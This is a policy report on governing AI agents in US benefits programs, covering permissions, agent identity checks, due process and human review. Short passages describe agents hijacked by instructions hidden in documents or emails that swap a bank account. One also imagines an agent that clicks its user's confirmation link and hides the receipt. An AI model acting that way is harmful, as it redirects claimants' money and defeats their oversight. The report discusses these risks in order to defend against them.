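*Designing for delegation*, by the US government technology contractor Ad Hoc, offers a practical way to set limits: users decide what an agent should do in a specific situation, rather than choosing a level of "autonomy." For example, if an agent finds an old address while renewing a business license, the user chooses whether it should stop, suggest the new address for approval or update it automatically. Concrete choices like these are easier to understand, but benefits agents shouldn't always offer the automatic option, because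 a new address on a SNAP case may mean a different rent or household.

Ad Hoc also suggests a log of completed actions with buttons to pause or reverse them. In its mock-up, an agent pays a fee and files the license renewal around 2:30 a.m. while its user is offline. Pausing would work for benefits, but reversing often wouldn't. Once a state has received a report of higher income, deleting it from the agent's log doesn't remove it from the case file, and the user may need to call the agency or appeal.

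An agent's authority can also become unclear as it keeps working after the original request, according to DRCF, a forum of UK regulators. One solution is to end the permission when the task is done, so that an agent asked to find a mortgage stops once its user has one. A SNAP agent should lose its power to submit anything once the application is finished, but it should keep sending reminders after approval until the user tells it to stop, because many eligible people lose their benefits at renewal.

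## How can an agency tell whom an agent acts for?

A limited permission protects an applicant from her agent's mistakes only if the agency can see the limits. Usually it can't, because if she gives the agent her password or lets it work in her own browser, the agency records an ordinary login. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, argues that the agency has to check who runs an agent and what its user has allowed when the agent declares itself, and otherwise has to limit the harm a request can do without knowing whether a person or a program made it.

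Some agents that run on a developer's servers already sign their web traffic. Others operate the user's browser or phone and send the same cookies and device details the user would. Bot detection can sometimes identify software from its behavior, but it can't show whether the account holder asked for the action. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

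This distinction could matter years later if an undeclared agent reports the wrong income and the state accuses its user of fraud. The state's log would show that the figure came from her account, but an agency that has to prove intent shouldn't be able to rely on that log alone.

### The three checks

Loosemore proposes that a service run three checks on every consequential request from a declared agent. The first checks the digital signature of the operator, the company that runs the agent. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the service uses a matching public key to confirm that the operator sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. His rule is "No signature, no entry." Signatures let an agency block one faulty product without blocking others, though they don't show whether the software is any good.

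Next, the service checks that the person's permission covers the exact action and has not expired or been withdrawn. Permission to look up a claim's status would not cover withdrawing the claim.

The service then applies its own limits, such as caps, a list of allowed actions, and a new confirmation from the person before the agent does anything unusual or irreversible. It needs these limits because criminals can hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, and a hijacked agent may still have a genuine signature and permission.

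If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so she can stop or challenge what the agent did. If it fails, the service refuses and gives a reason. For benefits, the reason matters as much as the receipt, because an agent that doesn't learn of a refusal may tell its user that she has applied for SNAP when she hasn't. The delay could lose her benefits, since they run only from the day she files.

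Loosemore is encouraged by early payment schemes that combine a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a record, but he says he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits. One difficulty is that a service can cap the amount of a payment, but an answer on a benefits form has no amount to cap. A wrong "yes" to a question about who lives in the household can change months of payments.

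### A change of bank account

SNAP benefits go onto a card, but unemployment benefits can be paid by direct deposit. A hypothetical claimant, Ana Ruiz, receives $380 a week in unemployment benefits this way. She has opened an account ending in 4417 at a credit union and asks her agent to move her payments there. A thief with her password would make the same kind of request.

Suppose first that the agent identifies itself as an agent. The state confirms the operator's signature, then checks Ruiz's permission, which lets the agent change the payment account once, to the account ending in 4417, before Friday evening. If a malicious email has tricked the agent into substituting an account ending in 9020, the state rejects the request because the account numbers don't match. A general permission to "manage my payments" would have allowed the change.

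The state also treats every change of bank account as risky. It shows Ruiz the name of the new bank and the last four digits of the account number, and asks her to confirm with a fingerprint on her phone, which the agent can't supply. Her receipt lists the old and new accounts, the time, the agent's name and a number to call.

The state can easily undo the change until it sends money. If it waits three days before using a new account and Ruiz objects on the second day, she loses nothing. If it sends $380 to a thief the next morning, restoring her old account number won't bring the money back. But a delay can hurt honest claimants. If Ruiz's old bank has closed her account, the state has nowhere to pay her in the meantime, so staff need a way to release the money to the new account early once they have spoken to her.

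Now suppose the agent logs in with Ruiz's password, through her own browser. The state has no signature or permission to check. It sees a request for a new account from a familiar device, and if a malicious email has changed the number, the state has nothing to compare it with. Only the confirmation, the delay and the receipt protect her, and they work only if the messages reach Ruiz herself. Some consumer agents can already use their owners' email. An agent with access to her inbox might open the confirmation message, click the link and archive the receipt before she sees either message. A code sent by text has the same weakness if the agent can read her texts.

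Because the state can't tell Ruiz, her agent and a thief apart, it should ask all of them for the same confirmation. This adds less of a burden than it may seem to, since an agency needs strong checks on payment changes even if nobody uses AI.

Developers also need a reason to declare their agents. If a signed request means more questions and longer waits than a shared password, they will build agents that log in as their users. In its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, NIST expects password sharing to spread unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path" for consumers. A state could let declared agents check a claim's status without a new login each time, or give them longer to finish a form before the site times out.

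### A permission that software can check

An agent that logs in with its owner's password can do everything the owner can, and the records don't show which of them acted. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one piece of software limited access to another, avoids both problems. Ruiz's agent would send her to the state's login page, where she would sign in without revealing her password to the agent. The page would list the permissions the agent is requesting, which she could approve or refuse. If she approved, the state would issue a token, a piece of data that the agent attaches to its requests in place of a password. The state checks the token with every request and can cancel it without locking Ruiz out. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds information about who signed in.

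Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad. For example, a permission called "edit claim" would let the agent change the bank account but also report a new job. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows much narrower permissions. The table shows how a state could use OAuth and its extensions to write Ruiz's permission.

| Part of the permission | In Ruiz's case | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
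| Person | Ana Ruiz, for her own claim | Changes to somebody else's claim |
| Agent | One named product from one operator | Use by other software |
| Service | The state unemployment agency | Use of the token on another website |
| Action | Replace the payment account | Reporting income or withdrawing an appeal |
| Detail | Account ending in 4417 | A substituted account number |
| Duration | One use, before Friday evening | Reuse after the task is finished |

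The second row needs extra protection because anyone who steals a simple "bearer" token can use it. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and points to a method called DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

If Ruiz's daughter is her representative and uses an agent, the state should be able to see both the daughter's authority and the part of it she gave the agent. Engineers are developing a specification, Transaction Tokens, to carry this information from one step to the next and narrow the authority along the way.

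None of this shows that Ruiz understood what she approved. She may have said only "sort out my payments," and software turned that into the terms on the screen. Loosemore considers this translation the new problem, because another organization must be able to enforce the resulting limits without learning more about the person than it needs. A valid token also doesn't make the agent's information accurate, so an agent with permission to report income can still report the wrong amount.

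More approval screens won't necessarily help. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until she accepts one. Agencies could require fresh confirmation only for a few actions, such as changing the payment account or mailing address. For routine work, a user could approve a short plan in advance, and the agent would ask her again only if it needed to depart from the plan.

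### NIST's work so far

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the results won't be binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers and regulators ask for. NIST planned listening sessions for finance, health care and education but none about benefits, though Medicaid could arguably come up under health care.

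The part most relevant to delegation is a draft concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, can work for agents. The project would cover how to tell agents from humans, control agents' access, link them to particular users, log their actions, and trace the prompts and data behind those actions. The paper leaves most of its questions open, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorization so that neither can later be denied.

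The project would begin with agents that organizations run themselves. Booth and colleagues leave out "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, though later stages could cover public-facing or individual agents. A state could use the first results to manage an agent that reads pay stubs for it, but not to recognize a claimant's Muse agent on its website. This order makes sense for NIST, because an organization has much more control over its own agents than over anyone else's. Benefits offices need the reverse order, because consumer agents that can act are already more common than agents run by the offices.

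Progress since spring has been modest. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo 2026), the notice for a November talk, still called the demonstration project "planned." NIST's cybersecurity center now publishes material and takes comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI," for "super intelligence," is the center's current term for AI). On October 27 it added a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth 2026), to its series.

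NIST has finished one document that a state could use now. On September 15, NIST (2026) published guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A state that adopted OAuth for agents would have to do all three well, particularly revocation, because a claimant who dismisses her agent expects its access to stop.

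Many other organizations are working on parts of the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight and finds less duplication than one might expect between the two main bodies that set web and internet standards. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is studying how to give an agent its own credential tied to its user, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases. In August a US intelligence official, Doug Cossa, said the federal government lacked a unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A state that wants to accept agents soon will probably have to extend its existing login system, as Loosemore recommends.

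### Should people be entitled to use an agent?

An agency could avoid much of this work by refusing agents. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that services should need a good reason to refuse them. They write that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that can prove she authorized it. The agent needs no right of its own because she is exercising hers through it. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, and to a web browser, which sites normally let visitors choose.

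They wrote about private platforms such as Amazon, but their case is in some ways stronger for benefits. A company can object that a human stand-in gets something for free that he would otherwise have to buy. A state can't make that objection, and SNAP already accepts human representatives. But those representatives need written authorization, so a right to use an agent wouldn't entitle the agent to sign.

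Pattison and colleagues combine this entitlement with disclosure by both agents and platforms. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms would have to reveal what they allow, what they block and why. When a person could have visited a site anonymously, her agent would have to show only that somebody had authorized it. An agent could therefore look up SNAP's income limit without giving its user's name. Pattison and colleagues expect disclosure to discipline platforms, because users can leave a site that blocks their agents. SNAP applicants have only one agency to go to, so the third part of the proposal matters more for benefits.

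Under that third part, restrictions would have to address concrete risks. Evidence of a risk could come from incidents or safety tests, but speculation wouldn't be enough. A restriction would have to suit its aim, be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and have drawbacks that don't outweigh its benefits. Preventing fraud, limiting server load and protecting other people's privacy would be legitimate aims.

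Current US law gives users much less. Website owners can forbid automated access in their terms of service, and if someone gets around their technical barriers, they can invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about shopping agents, Pattison and colleagues see an emerging rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. The case isn't settled, and in March 2026 a court temporarily allowed the agents on Amazon. If courts applied such a rule to a benefits website, Ruiz's consent would not be enough. States could remove the uncertainty by publishing the terms on which they accept agents. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a federal bill on agents' access to platforms, but Congress has not passed it.

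### Fraud, account takeover and privacy

Agencies have good reasons to be cautious. A criminal with 1,000 stolen passwords could use agents to try all of them overnight, and an honest claimant's agent can be deceived by a trick that she would have noticed. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. That standard would rule out using agents for benefits claims, but it is meant for organizations deciding whether to run their own agents. Those organizations can usually keep doing the work another way, while a claimant without an agent may miss a deadline.

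A ban on all automated access would be a poor way to stop theft. Suppose a state website gets 100,000 logins a month, 2,000 of them by claimants' agents and 50 by thieves' software. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of automated logins and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Enforcing the ban with this detector would block 45 logins by thieves, 1,800 by claimants' agents and about 980 by people using no agent. Fewer than one in 60 of the blocked logins would be a thief's. The real share could be even lower, because thieves try harder to look human and people who use assistive technology may look automated. Confirming every change of bank account would make it harder for all the thieves to redirect a payment and would leave most other users undisturbed. Pattison and colleagues' test therefore justifies the confirmation but not the ban.

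Some narrower restrictions would also pass. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. An agency could therefore reasonably cap how often an agent reloads a page, just as it might limit requests during a surge. It could also bar an operator whose agents repeatedly file false answers. Whenever it blocks an agent, it should tell the claimant at once so that she can file another way before the day ends.

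Privacy is a separate problem because a benefits file describes a whole household. Ruiz can agree to let an AI company see her own wages, but her roommate and her sister's children haven't agreed to share their information. An agent with her password could read whatever the website shows about any of them, while a narrow token from the state could let the agent upload a pay stub without seeing other people's Social Security numbers. Even agencies that distrust agents therefore have a reason to offer a declared route, since claimants who want to use an agent will otherwise share their passwords.

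Disclosure also creates a privacy risk, because an agency could include the fact that a claimant uses an agent in a fraud score. The agency should use the information for security and to trace errors, and keep it out of eligibility decisions.

Better records would help with fraud and disputes. Hijacked agents with too much access can look legitimate in audit logs, according to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes two coalitions' request that records distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did. In Ruiz's case, the state would keep the permission naming account 4417 next to the request naming account 9020. Without the permission on file, the log would show only that someone using her account had asked for the change.

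### People without digital identity or a device of their own

These methods work best for a claimant who has her own online account, phone and inbox. Many people on benefits lack at least one of these. Online identity checks often rely on a current photo ID, a credit history or a phone contract. If a state let only people who pass these checks authorize an agent, it would exclude some of the people an agent could help most.

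Authorizing an agent shouldn't require stricter proof than claiming the benefit, and SNAP's identity rule is flexible. A person could give permission by phone, at an office, or in a signed note like the ones Massachusetts accepts for human helpers, and staff could enter it with the same limits and expiry date as a digital permission. Paper is easier to forge, so a signed note might let the agent only check a case and upload documents until staff had spoken to the claimant.

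People share devices, so a familiar device is weak evidence of who is asking. If two brothers use one phone and the older one's agent stays logged in, the younger one could ask it to report his new job, and the wages could end up on his brother's claim. The agency should display the name on the claim and require a fresh sign-in before it accepts a report. An agent's access should also end when its user signs out of a library computer.

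Confirmation can even help the wrong person. A controlling partner who holds the household's only phone can approve a change of bank account by text, then intercept the letter about it. A claimant should be able to choose how the agency confirms changes, including by a call to a number she trusts or a visit to an office. She should also be able to lock her payment details against online changes.

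These alternatives take little staff time if agencies reserve them for the riskiest actions. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claimants change their bank account in a month and a tenth of those can't confirm it digitally. The resulting 20 calls would take one employee a little over seven hours at 22 minutes each, about as long as a SNAP call took in Missouri.

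## What should be required of an agency's own agents?

An applicant's agent can damage a claim, but only the agency can refuse it or stop payments. The agency's own AI agents may contribute to those decisions by gathering evidence, recommending an action or writing to the claimant. US courts set the main limits on such decisions about half a century ago, when officials did all of this work.

### What due process requires

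In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments a week after sending notice. The family could object in writing beforehand, but couldn't appear before an official until the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that due process requires a hearing before a government ends welfare. The notice must arrive in time and detail the reasons. The recipient must be able to question witnesses against her and present her case orally to an impartial decision maker, who has to give reasons and indicate the evidence behind them. The hearing needn't resemble a trial, and she may bring a lawyer but has no right to a free one.

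The Court was mainly concerned with what happens while a dispute is pending. Infoplease's *Goldberg v. Kelly (1970)* quotes Justice William Brennan's warning that ending aid too early may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits." Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because he feared that governments unable to remove people quickly would investigate applicants longer before paying them.

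Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government end a man's Social Security disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

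Disability benefits don't depend on being poor, and eligibility decisions rested largely on medical reports, so the Court thought an earlier hearing would add little. It left *Goldberg* in place for welfare based on need.

Suppose Maria Cole, the invented waitress, has been on SNAP for six months and earns about $980 a month. The agency's agent searches state wage records and mistakenly matches her to a job held by another woman with the same name. It adds that job's $900 a month to Maria's income and recommends ending her benefits because the total, $1,880, is over the limit.

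The first factor strongly favors Cole, since she would lose money for food. The second depends on how often such recommendations are wrong and how many of the errors a review would catch. If ten of every 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer who spends 25 minutes on each case catches six of them, reviewing all 100 at $45 an hour costs the agency $1,875, or about $310 for each household protected. A household that wrongly loses $240 a month for three months loses $720, so the review is worthwhile.

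If only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, protecting each household would cost $6,250, and the agency would have a better argument for a lighter check. But the agency still couldn't drop the notice or the hearing, which *Goldberg* requires no matter how accurate the agent is.

An agency can't do this calculation without knowing its agent's error rate. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that evaluation is part of due process, since an agency that hasn't tested its system can't tell whether its system or its staff poses the greater "risk of erroneous deprivation." This is their reading of *Mathews* and not a rule the Supreme Court has announced, but it's hard to see how an agency could weigh the second factor without testing. Agencies also have to measure more than the average error rate, because an agent that is wrong in 1% of all cases could be wrong in 15% of those involving people with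 common names.

### Disclosure and a route to a person

An agency should tell people when they are talking to AI and when AI has influenced a decision about them. Otherwise a claimant may mistake a chatbot's guess for an official ruling. Ho and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants with housing vouchers. If a benefits chatbot wrongly told someone she needn't report a cash job, she could later be accused of fraud. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) warn of this danger in *Rethinking the Loop*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a network that fights benefit cuts made through technology.

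Disclosure alone won't protect claimants, because many people accept a chatbot's answers even after a warning. The agency should also keep a copy of each conversation and shouldn't accuse people of fraud for honestly following its own agent's advice.

APHSA's August 2025 brief, *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization*, reports on three focus groups with 13 current or recent SNAP participants from six states. They wanted to know how and why an agency was using AI, what would happen to their data, and how they could give feedback. These questions make a good list of what a disclosure should answer. Participants also wanted the information available by mail, by phone or in person as well as online. Thirteen people, most of them from cities, can't represent everyone on SNAP, and the groups included no agency staff. The organizers also told participants that SNAP policy doesn't allow AI to make decisions,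 which may have softened their views.

Participants generally thought a chatbot could help with very simple cases but didn't trust it with complicated ones. Many worried that AI would lead to fewer workers and more distance from those who remained, though one group suggested a chatbot might treat them with more dignity than a person would. People should therefore be able to choose a human without having to show that their case needs one.

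Being able to choose a human means little if the chatbot answers in seconds and a human answers after three hours. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, published by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), advises agencies to let people opt out without penalty, tell them how long they will wait, and monitor those waits. When a person takes over, the software should pass on the whole conversation so that the claimant needn't start again. A benefits standard should also require the agency to extend a deadline if someone asks for a human before it passes and the agency can't provide one in time.

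Agencies can easily cut too many staff after they introduce a chatbot, because the chatbot tends to take the easy calls. Suppose an office gets 1,000 calls a week at 22 minutes each, which takes 367 staff hours. A chatbot resolves 700 of them, and the remaining 300 take 35 minutes each, or 175 hours in total, so the work falls by about half. If the office cut its staff by 70% to match the calls the chatbot took, it would have 110 staff hours a week and could answer only 189 of the 300 calls.

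### Access without a screen or without English

Some people can't use an online service. *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net* (Scott, 2026), an opinion piece about Connecticut, points out that digital access requires a working phone, internet, data, language access, digital skills and time. APHSA's participants agreed that there should always be an alternative to a public-facing AI system, whatever they thought of AI.

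The alternative has to be equally good. A paper form should get the same filing date as an online one, and the agency should compare how long each route takes and how many procedural denials it produces. Paper costs more to handle, but an agency can scan it and process it with the same document tools. People who apply on paper could then also benefit from the time the software saves, instead of waiting behind everyone who applied online.

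The reasoning in *Goldberg* also supports language and disability access. The Court found it inadequate for New York to let recipients object only in writing, partly because many couldn't write well enough to make their case. A voice agent that misunderstands someone with a speech impairment also keeps her from making her case, as does a chatbot that works well only in English. Small translation errors can matter too. If a Spanish version of a SNAP form asks about "family" instead of "household," an applicant may list a brother who lives with her but buys and cooks his own food, and the agency may wrongly count his wages.

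To test for such problems, CHAI's enrollment guide has the tester create cases with identical income and household size, change only the language, age or disability, and compare errors, delays and extra steps. If the results differ and no policy explains the difference, the agency has found a fairness problem. The test works best when native speakers and disabled people help write the cases, because a developer who doesn't speak Spanish may not think of the difference between a family and a household.

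### Reasons a claimant can check

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that benefit notices often give confusing, contradictory or vague reasons, and that people may need several office visits or hours on the phone to find out more. If Cole's notice said only "your income is over the limit," she might send in her pay stubs again, which wouldn't fix the problem. If it said "we counted $900 a month from the Harbor Hotel," she would know at once what was wrong.

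A notice should tell the claimant which facts were used, where they came from, which rule was applied, and what she can send to challenge the decision. The safest way to produce such a notice is to have ordinary software copy the facts from the case record. A language model could then translate or simplify the text, and a separate check could confirm that no amount or date has changed.

*Goldberg* also gives claimants a chance to confront the witnesses against them. Cole can't cross-examine a language model, and any explanation it gave at the hearing might be unrelated to its earlier recommendation. Before the hearing, the agency should give her the wage record and the log of the agent's actions. It should also send an employee to the hearing who can answer questions about both. If a supplier's contract keeps that material secret, the agency shouldn't use the product for adverse actions.

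Hearings protect people only if the hearing officer is willing to disagree with the software. According to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, officers often defer to an algorithm's decision, or can't reach a different one because the algorithm has replaced the criteria they would have used. An officer should decide Cole's case afresh from the evidence and give the agent's recommendation no weight of its own.

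### Correcting records and limiting their reuse

If Cole wins her appeal but the second job stays in her file, the agent will find it again next quarter and again recommend ending her benefits. The agency therefore has to correct the record as well as the decision, mark the match as false so that no agent reuses it, and tell every other program that received the information. Many states run SNAP, Medicaid and cash assistance on connected systems, so one woman's wages could otherwise end another's food assistance and then her health coverage. Claimants can often spot such errors because they know which jobs they have held. An agency could show them matched data and ask whether it's right before acting on it.

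Agents also collect information that claimants never meant as evidence. A claimant might ask a chatbot whether her benefits would change if her boyfriend stayed three nights a week. If the agency used that question in a fraud score, people would soon stop asking such questions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that combining data from many sources can also expose families to unwarranted child welfare investigations or immigration enforcement. A standard should let the agency use a conversation to answer the claimant's question, correct mistakes and settle disputes about what its chatbot said. Any other use, including training a supplier's model, should require a separate legal basis and clear notice to the claimant.

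This limit conflicts with the need to keep records long enough to find and compensate people whom an agent has harmed. Agencies could reduce the conflict by keeping the evidence behind a decision for as long as someone might challenge it, and deleting general questions much sooner unless the claimant asks to keep them. Fraud investigators don't need access to either kind of record just because the agency stores it.

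### When human reviewers catch mistakes

Most proposals rely on a human to prevent harmful decisions. Sanders (2023), in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, borrows the idea from military policy on weapons that can select their own targets. He wants agencies to give AI more freedom with routine tasks and keep it on a "short, tightly controlled leash" when it affects people's rights. Before Robodebt, he notes, Australian compliance officers contacted people whose records didn't match to try to resolve the difference. Unlike a reviewer who sees only a recommendation and an "approve" button, those officers could find out what was true.

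Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban summarize research showing that, even after training, people find it hard to judge whether an algorithm's advice is accurate. They often follow bad advice despite evidence against it, and sometimes miss a problem because the software didn't alert them to it. One of these studies, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that people followed algorithmic advice more readily when it matched stereotypes. Human review can therefore add to a system's bias instead of removing it. In the trial with benefits advisers in Los Angeles, wrong suggestions also made the advisers much worse at questions they could mostly answer correctly on their own.

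Reviewers do better if they form their own judgment first. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice did less harm when people saw it only after making an initial decision. In Cole's case, the reviewer would open the wage record and her application before seeing the agent's recommendation, and might notice that the two birth dates differ. This loses much of the time the agent was meant to save, so agencies should reserve it for adverse actions. If the review queue contained only cases in which the agent recommended ending benefits, the reviewer could also guess the recommendation. Adding some cases in which the agent found no problem would make it harder to guess.

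Review also takes time that agencies may not have. Suppose an agent recommends ending benefits in 600 cases a week, and three reviewers have 35 hours each, which allows ten and a half minutes per case. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, they can do only 252, and the other 348 households will either wait or lose their benefits without a proper check. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend adding reviewers as the number of algorithmic decisions grows. They also suggest that agencies consider "presumed positive determinations" when oversight delays decisions, which would let those 348 households keep their benefits until someone had checked their cases.

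That default would matter most in an emergency. Ho and colleagues report that some state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims during the pandemic. One state thought it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. If a rule requires human review but doesn't specify what happens when reviewers run out of time, it will fail when the most people depend on it.

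CDT and its partner also want reviewers to see the original data, know the system's common errors and have clear authority to overrule it. Managers shouldn't reward speed, and they should track how often staff disagree with the system and investigate if that rate suddenly drops.

The rate at which reviewers overrule an agent is hard to interpret by itself. They would overrule it in 5% of cases if it were wrong in 5% and they caught every mistake, but also if it were wrong in 20% and they caught a quarter of the mistakes. To tell these situations apart, a second group of staff has to decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include cases the agent didn't flag, since reviewing only recommended denials won't reveal a family it should have flagged for faster help.

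Some safeguards work even when a reviewer is inattentive. CDO Magazine's *AI Governance* recommends placing a fixed set of rules between an agent and the official database, so the database rejects any change that breaks law or policy. A state could program its case system to refuse any cut in benefits that lacks a named reviewer, a list of evidence and a notice to the claimant. These rules wouldn't show whether the reviewer read the evidence, but they would stop the agent from bypassing the review.

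Someone also has to be able to suspend the agent when reviewers keep finding the same mistake. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is optional for agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends that each agent have one accountable owner, who should come from the business side rather than the IT department if the agent serves the public. In a benefits office, the owner should be an official who understands the program and has the power to switch the agent off, rather than a caseworker at the bottom of the hierarchy. Nava, which builds agents for caseworkers, observes that caseworkers are responsible for what an agent does, while clients bear the consequences.

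### Should approvals be easier than denials?

Since a wrong denial usually does more harm than a wrong approval, an agency could let agents handle approvals with little supervision and require full review of denials. Faster approvals would also leave staff more time for the cases that need them.

The main objection is that wrong approvals create debts. A SNAP household generally has to repay an overpayment even when the agency caused it. Suppose an agent renews 10,000 cases and pays 300 households $80 a month too much for six months, so that each owes $480. The state can usually recover the money by withholding 10% of later benefits, so a household on $240 a month would lose $24 a month for 20 months. The household would probably have spent the extra money long before the first letter about the debt arrived.

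This is a good reason to make approvals accurate, but a weak reason to make people wait. Before renewing a case automatically, the agency could show the claimant the income and household size it plans to use and ask her to correct any errors. It could then test a sample of approvals each month and fix recurring errors before large debts build up. If a claimant reported her circumstances truthfully and the agency's agent miscalculated, the agency should bear the cost. In SNAP, that would probably require changing federal rules, which direct states to pursue debts caused by their own mistakes.

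Presumed approvals have the same problem. A household that keeps its benefits only because the agency has no time for a review shouldn't later owe money because of the agency's delay. Until the law changes, the agency should at least warn people that they may have to repay the benefits, and let them decline the payments.

Justice Black's worry also applies here. If a standard protected only people already on a benefit, agencies could avoid it by demanding more proof from applicants. Denials of new applications therefore need the same quality of review as terminations. *Goldberg* concerned people already receiving aid, but the judge in Missouri's call center case applied due process to applicants too.

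An agent's "approval" can also deny a claimant most of her benefit, as when it approves $60 a month for someone entitled to $240. The table therefore sorts an agent's proposals by how they could affect the claimant. It assumes that a SNAP official must still certify every case, as federal law requires.

| What the agent proposes | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Remind someone about a renewal | None, but staff test a sample |
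| Ask for another document | Software confirms that the agency doesn't already hold the information |
| Renew the full benefit from matching records | The claimant can correct the figures, and an official does a short check |
| Approve a lower amount, or reject a deduction | Full review |
| Deny a claim over a missing document or interview | Full review, including an attempt to reach the person |
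| Reduce or end a benefit | Full review, then notice and the chance of a hearing |
| Treat a mismatch as possible fraud | An investigator gathers evidence, and the agent offers no opinion on intent |

The right level of review is hardest to set for document requests, because they can cause eligible families to drop out even if the agent never recommends a denial. If more people start losing benefits after an agent requests documents, the agency should require full review of those requests too.

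### Two guides for people who build agents

Two recent guides show how to put parts of this into practice. Cressman (2026) wrote *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* for the Urban Institute, a policy research organization. The playbook, published in August, covers agents for many public services, including chatbots that help people apply for benefits. Its four principles are to define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimize known risks, and create an accessible audit trail.

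The emphasis on records suits agents, which can act as well as give advice. For the same reason, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* concludes that agents need stronger oversight and auditability than ordinary generative AI does.

The playbook has separate practical guides for internal agents, which staff use, and external ones, which the public uses. This distinction helps with design because a caseworker may recognize an error that an applicant would miss. But it is a poor guide to risk, since an internal agent that leaves a pay stub out of a case summary can cause someone to lose benefits, while an external agent that gives office hours can do little harm. The playbook also isn't meant for organizations that buy a general chatbot for all their staff, so it offers little guidance on caseworkers pasting claimants' files into one.

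CHAI's guide is narrower and focuses more on claimants' rights. It covers new Medicaid enrollment, with a companion for people already enrolled, and gives separate advice to developers and "implementers," such as the state agencies that buy and run the software. It recommends paper and voice options, language at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, and appeals with human review and a full audit trail. It also recommends sending a case to a person when the software's confidence in an answer is low. For simple, predictable tasks, it advises agencies to consider fixed rules instead of AI.

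The guide also takes account of Medicaid's new work requirements, which require states to keep checking eligibility. It therefore recommends that software separate routine tracking from actions that may change someone's coverage. For example, an agent could record that a person hasn't yet reported her working hours and remind her, but that record alone shouldn't start the process of ending her coverage.

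Neither guide is binding. Cressman describes the playbook's recommendations as goals, and asks teams that can't meet them all to document the gaps and plan how to close them. That flexibility makes sense for a small team testing a prototype, but a state shouldn't be able to treat human review of terminations as a gap to close later. CHAI's guide contains the right rule, "No autonomous eligibility denial without review," but only in an appendix, as an example of a safety measure. It also recommends tracking the false denial rate for different groups and setting thresholds in advance, but lets each agency choose them.

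## How can these norms be written so that they can be tested?

An agency could meet a rule like "no denial without review" with anything from a three-second click to a 25-minute check of the evidence. To be testable, such a rule has to specify who must comply (the actor), what sets off the duty (the trigger), what the actor must then do, what evidence it must keep, and how good the results must be (the pass mark).

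### Two principles written as requirements

The table turns Propel's "assist, don't sign" and the principle that a claimant can reach a human into testable rules. Unlike Propel's wording, the signing rule makes no exception for terms the user has seen. The numbers are only examples.

| Part | Assist, don't sign | A person can reach a human |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company that operates the applicant's agent | The benefits agency, including for software that a contractor runs |
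| Trigger | A page or call requires a signature, a declaration or acceptance of legal terms | A claimant asks for a person, in any wording or language |
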